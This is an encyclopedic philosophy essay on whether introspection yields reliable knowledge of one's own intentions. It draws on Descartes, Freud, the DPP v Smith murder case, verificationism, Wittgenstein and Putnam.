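# Whether introspection gives reliable knowledge of one's own intentions

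## What it means to know one's own intentions

In philosophy, self-knowledge is knowledge of one's own mental states, including feelings, thoughts, beliefs, desires and intentions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003), most philosophers since Descartes, in the seventeenth century, have believed that it differs markedly from other knowledge, though they disagree about how. *Introduction to Knowing Our Own Minds* (2000) lists three marks of self-knowledge: immediacy, authority and salience. Roughly, people say what they think without working it out from evidence, others ordinarily take their word for it, and people are rarely unaware of what they think.

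As the philosopher Vierkant remarks, it seems obvious that I know my own intentions in a different way from yours, since I apparently have to watch what you do to learn yours. Introspection is the usual name for a way of learning about one's own current mental states that is not available to anyone else. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010), the process must at least aim at knowledge of a mind, of one's own mind only, and of what is going on in it now or was going on a moment ago. A woman who discovers that she is angry by seeing her face in a mirror has learned something about her mind, but few philosophers would say that she introspected.

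### Four things a person might report

Suppose Ruth gets up from her desk and says she is going to the kitchen for water. We could ask her at least four different questions about this, and she may be well placed to answer some but not others.

One is her plan. Ten minutes ago, perhaps, she settled on fetching a glass of water as soon as she had finished the page.

Another kind of intention is Ruth's intention in acting, which is what she is up to as she crosses the room. She can have this without any plan. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) gives the example of someone who waves an arm intentionally without having planned to, and credits John Searle with the distinction between an intention formed in advance and an intention in action. Ruth can also have a plan without acting on it, since she might have meant to fetch water at noon and never stood up.

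A person may also be asked when she decided to do something. Deciding is an event, on a common view the momentary act of forming an intention, while the intention is a state that may last for seconds or years. Many intentions begin without a decision. Someone who fills a glass at the same tap every night at ten intends to fill it, but on most nights she never decides to. If you ask her when she decided, she may still give an answer, even though no answer would be right.

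The last question is what caused Ruth's decision. She will say that she was thirsty. Maybe she was, but a dull paragraph or the sound of somebody else running a tap may have got her out of the chair. Her answer is a claim about what led to what, not a description of her current state of mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that philosophers often suppose people learn about the bases of their own decisions much as they learn about those of other people's. So Ruth could be quite wrong about why she decided and still be right about where she is going. Without a further premise, mistakes about causes or timing don't show that people do not know what they intend.

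### Settled, wanting, expecting

To intend to do something is to be settled on doing it. A person can want to do something, or expect to do it, without intending to. Ruth may want a cigarette more than she wants water and still be weighing whether to have one. She may also be fairly sure, based on the last ten evenings, that she will end up smoking, and yet not have settled on it.

Intending and expecting are easy to confuse because we use the same words for both. "I'm going to sneeze" and "I'm going to the kitchen" have the same grammar. Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, distinguished expressions of intention from estimates of the future by the justification, if any, that the speaker gives for them. If you ask Ruth why she is going to sneeze, she will mention a tickle in her nose, which is evidence. If you ask why she is going to the kitchen, she will say what she wants there, which is a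 reason for going. *Prediction and Decision* (2026) makes the same point about deciding, which also gives a person a view of her own future, but one grounded in her reasons for acting rather than in evidence of likelihood. Knowledge of one's intentions seems so odd partly because Ruth can tell you what will happen in the next minute without consulting any of the evidence a forecaster would use.

Ruth's intention as she stands up is a proximal intention, an intention to act now, as distinct from a plan for later.

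The ordinary definition of intention as a state of mind works for most purposes, but it is disputed. Most philosophers of action have accepted it since the late 1970s, when Donald Davidson came to accept that a person can intend to do something without having taken any steps towards it. Some followers of Anscombe disagree. Michael Thompson, for example, holds that to intend to do something is already to be in progress towards doing it, however feebly. If he is right, a person who knows her intention knows something about what she is doing, and it is misleading to picture her as inspecting an item inside her mind.

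### Intention and intentional content

Philosophers also use "intentional" in a sense that has no special connection with purposes. Intentionality is the power of minds to be about things or to represent them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* warns against confusing it with intention, which is one of many states of mind that have this power. Ruth believes that the tap works, and she may fear that the glasses are all dirty. Neither state is an intention, but each is about something, and what a thought is about is its intentional content.

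A propositional attitude is a state that consists in taking an attitude to a content. In the encyclopedia's example, Ava believes that the French politician Lionel Jospin is a Socialist. Believing is the attitude, and that Jospin is a Socialist is the content. Someone else could hope or fear the same thing. Intentions fit this pattern a little awkwardly, since people usually intend to do something, and philosophers disagree about whether "to go home" can always be turned into a proposition. But intentions certainly have content. Only its content makes Ruth's intention an intention to fetch water rather than her coat.

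The most radical objection to knowledge of one's intentions is that nothing in a brain is about anything. If someone could show this, they would not need a separate argument against intentions, because intentions, like beliefs and hopes, must be about something.

### The two halves of self-transparency

Self-transparency is the claim that anyone in a mental state knows they are in it and cannot be wrong about it. Applied to intention, it combines two distinct claims, that anyone who intends to do something knows they intend to do it, and that anyone who believes they intend to do something does intend to do it.

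(1) If S intends to do A, S believes that she intends to do A.

(2) If S believes that she intends to do A, she does intend to do A.

A defender of self-transparency holds that two claims about intentions are necessarily true. The first, called self-intimation or sometimes omniscience, is that if you have an intention, you know you have it. The second, called infallibility, is that if you believe you have an intention, you do have it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists both as peculiarities that people have claimed for self-consciousness. Either claim can be false while the other is true.

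A man who has turned down next year's projects, moved his savings and stopped learning the names of new colleagues may be settled on leaving his firm, even though the thought has never crossed his mind. He would be a counterexample to conditional (1) but not to (2), because he has not credited himself with an intention that he lacks. A woman may believe every January that she intends to learn Greek, and sincerely tell her friends so, without ever having been settled on it. Since she has overlooked no intention, her case would count against (2) only.

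A person can have a false belief about her own attitude and at the same time miss the attitude she really has. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kate trusts her mother, but her therapist mistakenly tells her that she distrusts her mother, and she believes him because she trusts him too. A defender of self-transparency can fairly reply that Kate relied on testimony, and can narrow the claim to say that if S believes *by introspection* that she intends to do A, then she does intend to do A. But if the condition becomes "by careful introspection", any mistake can be blamed on carelessness, and the claim is safe from counterexamples only because it no longer rules anything out. To avoid this, its defender needs a way to tell whether a person was careful that does not depend on whether she got the answer right.

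Few if any philosophers now hold that people are infallible or omniscient about all their mental states. The open question is how close people come to each, which can be measured by two different rates. The first is the probability that a person believes she has an intention, given that she has it. The second is the probability that she has it, given that she believes she does. Suppose one person has a hundred intentions in a week, recognises sixty of them, and never credits herself with one she lacks. Her rates are 0.6 and 1. Another person recognises all hundred of her intentions but also believes she has a hundred that she lacks. Her rates are 1 and 0.5. It makes little sense to ask which of them has the more reliable introspection without specifying which rate is meant.

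### Accuracy, grounding and privileged access

Even if people's beliefs about their own intentions were usually true, they would not amount to knowledge if they were true by luck.

Checking whether an introspective report is accurate requires some evidence besides the report, and researchers must choose which to trust when the two conflict. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Introspection* describes a practice of treating what people say about their minds as data, never taking it at face value, and favouring the best model built from neural and behavioural evidence when the two disagree. With sensations, it is hard to see where independent evidence would come from, because a brain scan can identify pain only after researchers have matched earlier scans with what people said they felt. There is more independent evidence for intentions, because they can be compared with what people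 then do. If Ruth says she intends to go to the kitchen, others can see whether she goes. This evidence is imperfect, since a phone call might interrupt her on the way, and her failure to arrive would not show that she had never meant to go.

A report can be accurate without being grounded. A grounded report depends causally on the state it describes, so that a different state would have produced a different report. Suppose a man takes the bus home every Friday and, out of habit, answers "the bus" whenever a colleague asks how he means to get home. This Friday he has decided to take the bus, so his answer is true. But it isn't grounded, because he would have given the same answer if he had decided to walk.

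Philosophers and psychologists use "confabulation" to mean a sincere account of one's own state or reasons that is false or ungrounded. By this definition, the man on the bus is confabulating because his account is ungrounded, even though it is true. Lying doesn't count as confabulation because it is insincere.

Grounding does not guarantee accuracy either. A clock that is always ten minutes slow is sensitive to the time but never shows the correct time. Similarly, a person might report each of her decisions as happening slightly later than it did, always by the same amount. Her reports would be wrong, but they would still contain a good deal of information about when she decided.

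Privileged access also requires that a person know her own state better than an observer with the same outward evidence. Suppose that Ruth notices herself walking towards the kitchen with an empty glass and concludes that she intends to get water. Her conclusion is accurate, and it is grounded, since a different intention would have sent her somewhere else. But her flatmate could have reached the same conclusion just as well by watching her. Carruthers (2011), in *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive*, argues that people always know their own thoughts in roughly this way, and that evidence from cognitive science contradicts the usual assumption that they have a more certain way of knowing their own thoughts than other people's. On his account, Ruth has more evidence than her flatmate, such as her inner speech, but she still has to interpret it. It follows that a person can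 report her intentions very accurately without having privileged access to them. In that case, the privileged access people credit themselves with is a large amount of evidence, which they have because they are always around to observe themselves.

Deciding complicates this picture, because it does not look much like finding something out. If you ask Ruth whether she intends to come to dinner on Saturday, she may have no answer until she has thought about who will be there and how early she has to be up on Sunday. Answering a question about one's own mind by considering the world is called the transparency method. Gareth Evans gave the standard statement of it when he said that to answer whether he thinks there will be a third world war, he must attend to just what he would attend to if the question were whether there will be one. (Despite its name, the method is unrelated to self-transparency,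 and someone can use it while rejecting both conditionals.) Sarah Paul has given a related account of intention. She holds that someone who decides to do something, or remembers deciding to do it, can rationally conclude that they intend to do it, since deciding normally suffices for intending.

Ruth's answer after such a decision passes the test of grounding, because if she had decided to stay at home she would have said so. But it may not show whether she already intended to come before she was asked. Critics of the transparency method raise this objection about belief, where considering the question can produce a new belief instead of revealing an old one. Some of them doubt that the method extends to intentions at all.

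A person may also form an intention because she has announced it. For example, someone might tell a room full of friends that she is going to run a marathon, and become settled on it only then, with everybody looking at her. Her announcement comes true, but her intention did not produce it. Victoria McGeer compares this kind of self-knowledge to that of a driver, who, unlike a passenger, can make the car go where she says it is going.

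### Three positions

The Cartesian position holds that only the person who has a mental state can know it directly. Ruth would then be bound to be right about what she intends, at least if she attends with the care Descartes asked for. Other people would have to rely on her word or infer her intentions from her behaviour.

Verificationism is the view that a statement has factual meaning only if observation could in principle bear on its truth. If Ruth's words seem to describe something only she could ever check, a verificationist will say either that they state no fact or that they concern things others can observe, such as what she does next and what she would do if the tap ran dry. The verificationist objects to her report because no one else could show it to be false, which a Cartesian considers a strength.

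Eliminativism here means the view that there are no propositional attitudes and no intentional content. It rejects folk psychology, the everyday explanation of behaviour by beliefs, desires and intentions. The philosopher Alex Rosenberg defends it partly by arguing that consciousness is no guide to how cognition works. Eliminativists can accept that Ruth's mouth feels dry, but they deny that she is in any state that is about water. They cannot object that (1) or (2) is false, because if there are no intentions or beliefs, the "if" clause of each conditional is never satisfied and both are trivially true. They object instead to the words "intends" and "believes", and to Ruth's sentence only because she means it as a description of something in her head.

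## Descartes on the mind's awareness of its own acts

Descartes wrote no treatise on introspection, so readers have to piece together his view from definitions, replies to critics and private letters. They disagree about what it was.

In *Selections from the Principles of Philosophy* (2003), John Veitch's translation of a textbook published in 1644, Descartes defines thought as everything that happens in us such that "we of ourselves are immediately conscious of it". This includes willing, understanding, imagining and sensing. He argues that if I say "I walk, therefore I am" and mean the movement of my legs, the conclusion is not certain, because I may be dreaming in bed. If I mean only my consciousness of walking, he calls the knowledge "manifestly certain".

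For Descartes, an act of will is therefore conscious by definition. If Ruth willed to get up from her desk to fetch water, she must have been conscious of willing it. Otherwise it would not have been a thought, and so not an act of will.

In the Fourth Objections to Descartes's *Meditations* (1641), the theologian Antoine Arnauld argued that a mind may contain things it is not aware of. His example was an infant in the womb, which has the power to think but does not know it. Descartes replied by distinguishing the mind's acts from its powers. We are always actually conscious of the acts, he wrote, but we are conscious of a power only potentially, in that we become aware of it when we set about using it. If we cannot become aware of a supposed power in this way, we may deny that it is in the mind. He thought the infant is conscious of its thoughts from the start and later forgets them.

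Arnauld pressed the point again in 1648. Descartes replied that an infant's first thoughts, such as the pain it feels when wind distends its intestines, are direct and not reflective. An adult can notice, while feeling something, that he has never felt it before, and Descartes called this second perception reflection. The philosopher Elliot Samuel Paul discusses this reply in *Descartes’s Anti-Transparency and the Need for Radical Doubt* (2018).

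The distinction between acts and powers matters for intentions because an intention can last much longer than an act. Suppose Ruth decides to fetch water ten minutes before she stands up, and in between she thinks about the page in front of her. Descartes does not discuss such a case. In his scheme her plan looks more like a power than an act, since it consists largely in what she is ready to do, and he never claimed that people are always conscious of their powers. His claim that the mind is aware of its own acts fits the moments when she decides and sets off better than the time between.

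Descartes came closest to discussing intention in his last book, which Jonathan Bennett has translated into modern English as *The Passions of the Soul* (2010). In article 19, Descartes writes that we cannot will anything without perceiving that we will it, and that the perception and the volition are really the same thing. The French verb, *vouloir*, ordinarily means "to want", but Bennett notes that Descartes is thinking of something we do. Descartes's example, in article 18, is willing to walk, which is much like a proximal intention.

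Descartes's claim is strong because it treats willing and perceiving that one wills as the same event. An inner sense that detected volitions might sometimes miss one, as a smoke alarm can miss a fire. But if Ruth's willing and her perceiving that she wills are a single event, she cannot will something without perceiving it. This supports one half of self-transparency, that anyone who intends something knows it. It gives less support to the other half, that anyone who believes she intends something does intend it. A woman who wrongly believes that she intends to learn Greek has a belief about her will, and Descartes has said only that *perceiving* a volition is the same as having one.

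### Paul's case that self-knowledge is hard

This view is hard to reconcile with the third part of Descartes's earlier *Discourse on the Method* (1637). There he says that to find out what people really believed, he watched how they acted and gave less weight to what they said, partly because people are often ignorant of their own beliefs. He explains that believing something and knowing that one believes it are different acts of thinking, and that people often do the first without the second.

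Descartes's mature theory of judgment sharpens the tension with article 19. In that theory, the intellect presents an idea and the will assents to it or holds back, so forming a belief is itself an act of will. If people cannot will without perceiving that they will, it is hard to see how they could believe without knowing that they believe.

Paul answers that perceiving or being conscious of a thought is not yet knowing it, at least in the demanding sense of knowledge that leaves no room for doubt. He separates two claims that readers have attributed to Descartes:

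- Transparency through having: if S has a thought, S has certain knowledge of that thought.
- Transparency through introspection: if S has a thought and introspects it, S has certain knowledge of that thought.

Many philosophers, including Anthony Kenny and Gilbert Ryle, found the first claim in Descartes. To get it from his definition of thought, they need the further premise that consciousness is sufficient for certain knowledge, and Paul argues that Descartes rejected that premise. The standard English translation obscures the difference between consciousness and knowledge by translating both *conscientia* (consciousness) and *cognitio* (knowledge) as "awareness". Article 28 of the *Passions* is good evidence for Paul's reading. Descartes writes there that the people most strongly stirred by their passions are not the ones who know them best. He also distinguishes a broad use of "perception",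 for any thought that is not a volition, from a narrow use for evident knowledge.

Other scholars have retreated to the claim about introspection, which lets them read the *Discourse* as describing people who have not looked inward. But Paul collects passages in which Descartes describes people who do look inward and still get something wrong or miss something. A person may mistake an act of pure conceiving for an act of imagining, or overestimate how firmly he believes, especially in matters of faith. He may think he perceives something clearly when he is only in the habit of believing it. He may be unsure what one of his sensations represents, or have the idea of a triangle in mind without noticing that its angles must add up to two right angles.

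Paul explains these failures by Descartes's general theory of knowledge, which holds that a person knows something with certainty only if his intellect perceives it clearly and distinctly. A perception is distinct when everything in it is clear. In Descartes's example, someone who steps on a nail perceives the pain very clearly but confuses it with an obscure judgment that something in his foot resembles the pain. The remedy is to doubt that the foot exists. The pain will still feel as if it were in the foot, but he will no longer judge that it is there, which leaves him with a distinct perception of a sensation. On this reading, a person gets certain knowledge of his own mind through radical doubt, and introspection without it is not enough.

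Paul goes further and concludes that, for Descartes, someone who has not been through radical doubt is not certain even that a thought exists. Paul relies partly on a 1637 letter to Silhon, in which Descartes admits that the *Discourse* has "a great defect" because it does not set out the strongest sceptical arguments and so does not properly show how certain the soul's existence is.

The traditional reading keeps some support. Besides calling the consciousness of walking manifestly certain, Descartes says in article 11 of the *Principles* that whenever we know anything, we are led with much greater certainty to knowledge of our own mind. Paul can reply that the book opens by asking its readers to doubt everything, so by article 11 they have already gone through that doubt. Article 12 is harder for Paul to answer. Descartes says there that people who have not philosophised in an orderly way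 fail to see all this because they did not distinctly apprehend the *nature* of the mind and confused themselves with their bodies. Someone can make that mistake and still be certain that they are thinking.

So Paul's more modest conclusion, that Descartes did not think people automatically know their own minds well, is secure. His bolder one is a reasonable reading of difficult texts. This section needs only the modest conclusion, but that conclusion leaves a gap about intentions, because none of the five cases of failed introspection involves deciding. Descartes blames the confusion of the passions on the soul's close alliance with the body, but he says that the soul itself causes its volitions. Paul reports that John Cottingham takes Descartes to hold that intellectual thoughts and decisions are transparent to us, while the contents of sensory thoughts are not.

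The remark in the *Discourse* is the best evidence against making an exception for the will, because Descartes counts assent as an act of will. But the remark seems to be about settled opinions, which show in how someone lives over months or years. People could fail to know that they hold such an opinion even if they were fully aware of each assent when they gave it.

On a third reading of Descartes, which Boris Hennig argues for in *Consciousness as Spontaneous Knowledge*, *conscientia* is an agent's practical knowledge of her own actions rather than introspection. Descartes never defined the word, so Hennig relies on how earlier scholastic writers such as Aquinas and Bonaventure used it. The agent has this knowledge because her action is her answer to the question of what to do. On this reading, Ruth knows what she wills by willing it, without having to observe anything. This fits article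 19 very well but fits the infant with wind less well, since a baby in pain hardly seems to be answering a question about what to do or think. Hennig replies to a similar worry about sensation that we can have practical knowledge of states we passively receive. But on his account we do this by fitting our perceptions to our other beliefs, and a newborn has few of those.

### Content, motive and cause

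If Descartes is right about the will, Ruth cannot will to go to the kitchen without perceiving that she wills it. How much does she perceive?

Someone who perceives her own act of will perceives at least some of its content. In the French of *Les passions de l'âme*, Descartes says that we perceive *que nous la voulons*, "that we will it", where "it" is the thing willed and not just a feeling of effort that might belong to any action. But we may not notice everything the content includes. A carpenter who wills to cut a triangular shelf has the idea of a triangle, and on Descartes's view that idea contains truths about its angles that may never have occurred to him. Knowing what one is trying to do also does not guarantee knowing what one is doing. In an example of Hennig's, someone who means to switch on the light rings the doorbell instead. He knows without investigation what he was trying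 to do, but he has to hear the bell to learn that he rang it.

Descartes's account leaves more room for error about motives than about volitions. Suppose Ruth offers to check a colleague's report out of envy. She is aware of willing to check it, but she may not recognize the envy. In article 26 Descartes says that the soul cannot feel a passion unless it truly has that passion, and that even in a dream we cannot feel sad without being sad. This is one of his strongest statements of infallibility, yet two articles later he calls the passions confused and obscure. The two statements are compatible if we can feel a passion correctly and still misjudge what it is. Ruth would then feel her envy as heat and restlessness about the report, but might sincerely attribute the feeling to high standards. Article 19 does not rule out this mistake, because it concerns her willing, and envy is not a volition.

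Descartes claims still less about our knowledge of causes. He says in article 17 that we experience our volitions as coming directly from the soul, and in the French he adds that they "seem" to depend on it alone, which describes how willing feels. He says that we usually know no immediate cause of joy or anger. His explanation of fear involves events that nobody perceives. The image of a frightening animal forms on a small gland in the brain, and fine particles of blood, which he calls animal spirits, flow from there into nerves that move the legs and nerves that alter the heart. A man running from a bear can tell you that he is afraid and means to get away, but not what is happening in the gland, and Descartes was wrong about the gland.

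Article 19 supports, at most, the claim that a person who wills to do something now perceives that she wills it, under some description of what it is.

### Freud's challenge

By the late nineteenth century, many scientists of the mind held that mental states are conscious by definition. According to Philosophy Talk's *The Puzzle of the Unconscious* (2019), Sigmund Freud often complained that philosophers dismissed his work because they considered unconscious mental activity a contradiction in terms.

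Cases of hypnosis are awkward for Descartes's view. In the essay's example, a hypnotist tells a man named Ludwig that he will jump up and down when he hears fingers snap. After Ludwig comes out of the trance, the hypnotist snaps his fingers and Ludwig jumps. When asked why, he says that he wants some exercise, or that he doesn't know and is just doing it.

Once Ludwig is jumping, he is wrong or ignorant about the cause, but Descartes never claimed that he would know it. Ludwig may still be perfectly aware of willing to jump. The period before the snap is more troublesome for Descartes. Ludwig walks about the room, apparently set to jump at a signal, but he would sincerely deny having any such plan if asked. If being set to jump in this way is an intention, he has an intention that he does not know about.

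Some of Freud's contemporaries replied that the state was conscious, but in a part of the mind cut off from the rest. William James wrote in 1890 that a person's consciousness may split into parts that ignore one another. Freud objected in 1915 that a consciousness its own possessor knows nothing about barely makes sense, and that once we allow a second consciousness, nothing stops us from adding a third and a fourth. Descartes could not have given this reply, because he held that half a soul is inconceivable.

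A Cartesian does better to say that Ludwig's state is not a thought. Gustav Fechner took this view when he wrote that ideas cease to exist in unconsciousness, although the bodily activity underlying them continues. Descartes could have taken it too. He observes that if a friend suddenly thrusts a hand at our eyes, we blink even though we know the friend is joking and do not want to blink, because the hand's movement causes another in the brain, which moves the eyelids without the soul's help. He says that we often walk and eat in the same way. Perhaps the hypnotist's words left a trace in Ludwig's brain, and the snap moves his legs as the hand moves the eyelids. In that case Ludwig does not will the jump, so he has no volition to overlook.

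The Philosophy Talk essay finds this implausible, since the hypnotist put an *idea* of jumping into Ludwig's head and ideas are mental. A Cartesian would deny that what stayed there was an idea. A better test would be how flexible Ludwig's behavior is. A blink is much the same in all circumstances. If Ludwig moved a chair out of the way shortly before the snap, or stayed within earshot of the hypnotist without knowing why, his state would be guiding his behavior as an intention does, and the comparison with a reflex would begin to fail. The essay's example of Carl Friedrich Gauss raises this difficulty more sharply. Gauss had tried and failed for two years to find a proof when the solution came to him in a flash, and he could not say what had connected it with what he knew before. If no thinking led up to the solution, then something other than thought can solve a mathematical problem.

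Descartes can refuse to call such processes thoughts, because he defined thoughts as conscious. No experiment could then find an unconscious volition. But this protects his claim about the will by making it less informative about people. Even if the claim is true, Ludwig doesn't know before the snap that he is going to jump, though the hypnotist does.

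## How an observer can establish what someone intended

The hypnotist knows what Ludwig is going to do because he planted the suggestion. Jurors in a criminal trial, by contrast, have to work out after the event what a stranger intended, and they may have good reason to distrust what he says about it.

### Ten seconds in Plumstead Road

*Director of Public Prosecutions v Smith* (1960), a House of Lords case, describes the death of a police constable, Leslie Meehan. On the evening of 2 March 1960, Jim Smith was driving through Woolwich in south-east London with stolen scaffolding clips in his car. Meehan, who knew him, came to the window and told him to pull over. Smith began to do so, then accelerated. Meehan clung to the side of the car for about 130 yards while it zigzagged up Plumstead Road. His body struck three oncoming cars, and he fell under a fourth and died.

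Smith gave several inconsistent accounts of his own state of mind. A constable testified that Smith came back to the scene and said "I only wanted to shake him off", but Smith denied saying it. On his arrest he said he hadn't meant to kill Meehan but hadn't wanted him to find the gear. He then said in a signed statement that he didn't think he had thought about the gear. At his trial he claimed not to have realised that Meehan was still hanging on, although his passenger remembered him saying "Let go, Bert."

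The prosecution argued that Smith had intended to cause grievous bodily harm, which means really serious injury. It never suggested that he meant to kill, but in English law killing someone with the intention of causing grievous bodily harm is also murder. The trial judge told the jurors that they could usually determine a man's intention only by inferring it from the circumstances, helped by a legal presumption that people intend the natural and probable consequences of their acts. He said that Smith was guilty if a reasonable man in Smith's place must have contemplated serious harm to the officer. The jury convicted Smith of capital murder, and he faced execution.

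The presumption that people intend the likely results of their actions is a sensible rule of thumb, since someone who puts a kettle on the stove usually intends to boil water. But it can fail when a person doesn't foresee the likely result, especially in a panic, or foresees it without intending it, as a marathon runner foresees sore legs.

The Court of Criminal Appeal thought the jurors should have considered whether Smith himself realised, in those ten seconds, how likely serious injury was. It reduced the conviction to manslaughter. The judges also distinguished a driver who deliberately drives an officer's body against oncoming cars from one who merely swerves to shake him off, though the two might look the same to a bystander.

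On 28 July 1960 the House of Lords, then the highest court of appeal, restored the murder conviction (ICLR, *DPP v Smith*, 1960). Lawyers usually date the case to 1961, the year of the volume that reports it. Viscount Kilmuir held that once the jurors were satisfied that Smith had voluntarily and unlawfully done something to someone, it did not matter what he had actually contemplated, or whether he had contemplated anything. Only incapacity to form an intent, insanity or diminished responsibility could have rebutted the presumption. Used in this way, the presumption no longer helped jurors find out what Smith intended, because they did not need to know.

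Kilmuir relied partly on *R v Philpot*, a 1912 case in which a man had strangled his wife. The foreman told the judge that the jurors were "unanimously and emphatically" of the opinion that the man had not realised the consequences of what he was doing. The judge reminded them of the rule about consequences and asked them to reconsider, and they found him guilty of murder. The jurors evidently thought they could tell what the man had realised.

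Parliament changed the law in section 8 of the *Criminal Justice Act 1967*, so that a jury is not bound to infer that someone intended or foresaw a result just because it was a natural and probable consequence of what he did. The jurors must decide whether he did intend or foresee it from all the evidence, drawing whatever inferences seem proper. In *Regina v. Woollin* (1998), Lord Steyn wrote in the House of Lords that section 8 had reversed the effect of *Smith*, and that murder had since then depended on what was in the mind of the accused.

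Intention in law is broader than the ordinary idea of being settled on doing something. In R v Woollin, the defendant had thrown his baby son onto a hard surface, and the prosecution accepted that he did not want to injure the child seriously. The House of Lords nevertheless approved a direction allowing jurors to find that a defendant intended serious injury if he foresaw it as virtually certain.

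Section 8 leaves jurors to decide what the accused himself intended, and there is an old argument that they cannot. If an intention is a private event that only its owner can observe, jurors have only the movements of his body and the sounds he makes to go on. R. A. Duff, in *Intention, Agency and Criminal Liability*, finds this view behind judges' remarks that nobody can look into an accused person's mind. On this view, a juror would have to reason by analogy with herself. She has noticed what goes on in her own mind when she steers a car in a certain way, and she supposes that something similar went on in Smith's.

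Duff makes two objections to this argument. The juror generalises from a single case, her own, to everybody else. She also could never check her conclusion, whereas a doctor who infers measles from a rash could look for the virus. Smith's own words would not help her. If she observes only bodies, she hears only noises when he speaks, and she must infer a mind behind them before she can take them as an account of anything.

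### The verificationist argument

Verificationists drew a different conclusion from the same difficulty. They argued that if nobody else could ever check a claim about a private event, the claim states no fact that jurors could understand, so the jurors are not missing a fact.

In *Psychology in Physical Language* (1932), Rudolf Carnap worked through the argument for the sentence "Mr. A is now excited".

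1. A sentence says no more than what someone could test about it.
2. Other people can test whether A is excited only by observing his body, including his face, his gestures, his pulse and what he does when they provoke him.
3. So if the sentence is supposed to add something beyond the state of A's body, nobody else can test the addition, and for them it means nothing.
4. So the sentence, as other people use it, describes the state of A's body.

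According to Carnap, a person tests a sentence by deducing from it what she should observe and comparing that with what she does observe. Two sentences have the same content if she can deduce exactly the same observations from both.

Carnap thinks A's excitement is whatever state of his body would make him answer vehemently and move about in agitation if someone provoked him. It is not the same thing as his waving arms. Carnap compares the sentence about A with "This wooden support is very firm." A support can look firm and then bend, just as A can look excited and turn out to be calm. Firmness is a physical structure that keeps the support from bending under a load, and few people would suppose that there is also a hidden power of firmness behind the structure. We can likewise describe A's state by what it would produce, even if we know very little about the nervous system.

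Carl Hempel argued along the same lines in *The Logical Analysis of Psychology* (1935), using the example "Paul has a toothache". An observer might test this sentence by checking whether Paul weeps and holds his jaw, whether he says his tooth hurts when someone asks what is wrong, whether the tooth is decayed, and whether his blood pressure and nervous system have changed in certain ways. Hempel held that the sentence is shorthand for a description of such test conditions and can be translated into physical terms without losing content.

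If they were right, a juror deciding whether Smith intended to hurt Meehan is in much the same position as an engineer deciding whether a beam is sound. The juror is trying to find out about a state of Smith that affected his steering and would have made him swerve again if the first swerve had failed.

Smith can tell us what he intended, but Carnap holds that we can use such a statement as evidence only if we take it to be about the state of Smith's body, and only to the extent that we have found Smith trustworthy. He argues that we have to understand a statement before we can consider whether to believe it. If nobody else can test a sentence about person A's anger, A's saying it does not make it testable. Carnap describes speech itself as "acoustic phenomena that issue from the mouths of certain vertebrates".

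Gilbert Ryle argued in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) that people learn their own motives in much the same way as they learn other people's, though they usually have more evidence about themselves. A woman might wonder whether she joined a choir for the music or because she likes one of the tenors. She could ask herself whether she would keep going if he left. Her friends could apply the same test and might well reach the answer before she does. Ryle's view is plausible for motives like hers, but less so for Ruth on her way to the kitchen, who doesn't seem to need any such test to know where she is going.

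Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) contains the best-known argument against treating words for mental states as labels for private objects. Wittgenstein supposes that everyone has a box with something in it called a "beetle", and that nobody can look into anyone else's box. People might have different things in their boxes, the things might keep changing, and some boxes might even be empty. None of this would affect how people used the word with one another, so if the word has a shared use, it is not as a name for the thing in the box. Wittgenstein was writing about pain. He accepted that people feel it, but rejected the idea that each person learns what "pain" means by attaching the word to something only that person can inspect.

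The same argument applies to "intend" if an intention is that sort of object. Smith and the jurors might each use the word for something different, and nobody could find out. But the beetle in the story affects nothing outside its box. If it scratched at the sides, or if the box grew heavier as it fed, the neighbours could learn a lot about it with the lid shut. We ordinarily suppose that intentions do have outside effects, because they lead people to act.

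### Pain without behaviour, and cadmium in the sun

By the 1960s few philosophers believed that all talk of the mind could be translated into talk of behaviour, but many still thought that some statements about behaviour followed from the meanings of mental words. Hilary Putnam (1968), in *Brains and Behaviour*, argued that none do. He imagines a community of "super-spartans" who have trained themselves never to wince, scream or sweat when they are in pain, though they admit to the pain if asked. Their descendants, the X-worlders, no longer admit it and pretend not to know the word. An X-worlder may be thinking that he will scream if the pain lasts another minute, and that screaming would disgrace his family. If this story is coherent, the statement that someone is in pain implies nothing about what he does, or even about what he normally does.

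A verificationist will say that the story is empty, because nobody could tell X-worlders from people who really feel no pain. Putnam replies that other methods might distinguish them even though behaviour could not. He first considers a pattern of electrical spikes that accompanies pain in ordinary human brains, but X-worlders' brains might work differently. So he supposes that scientists discover a new kind of wave coming from human brains, and find a simple way to decode it into English sentences that match what people are thinking. The same scheme then turns the waves from X-worlders' brains into coherent complaints about pain. Chance could hardly produce these complaints, and the only likely explanation seems to be that X-worlders feel pain.

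Putnam insists that this is ordinary scientific verification. Physicists concluded that the sun contains cadmium from certain lines in the spectrum of sunlight, although they had seen heated cadmium produce those lines only on earth. The conclusion about the X-worlders also remains open to revision. If scientists later picked up a second kind of wave that decoded into gloating about how well the first kind had fooled them, they would have to reconsider.

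Carnap had by then weakened his own first premise. In *Testability and Meaning*, he conceded that the early requirement of verifiability was oversimplified and had ruled out some good scientific sentences. He argued that observers can never completely verify even an ordinary claim about a physical object, and can only confirm it by degrees. The third step of the argument then no longer follows, because a claim about a state that nobody else observes can have meaning for other people if they can confirm it through the state's effects.

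Putnam's main example is pain, and his story applies less well to intention. Duff argues that we cannot conceive of people who never do what they intend. An intention to do something is a state that leads to doing it unless the person changes her mind or something prevents her. Even the X-worlders fit this account, since they intend to hide their pain and continually do so. A person might conceal one plan all her life, but it is hard to see what would make a state an intention if states of that kind had no connection to anyone's behavior.

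In *Perceiving* (1957), Roderick Chisholm identified a different flaw in the behaviourist programme. Behaviour reveals a mental state only if we make assumptions about the person's other mental states. Smith's swerve towards the oncoming cars shows an intention to injure if he believed that they would hit Meehan and wanted them to, but an intention to get away if he believed that Meehan would fall off first. So to define the intention to injure by what Smith would do, we have to mention his beliefs and desires, and to define his beliefs in the same way, we have to mention his desires and intentions again. Putnam likewise notes that we cannot say how a creature with a certain preference would behave without referring to its other preferences and beliefs.

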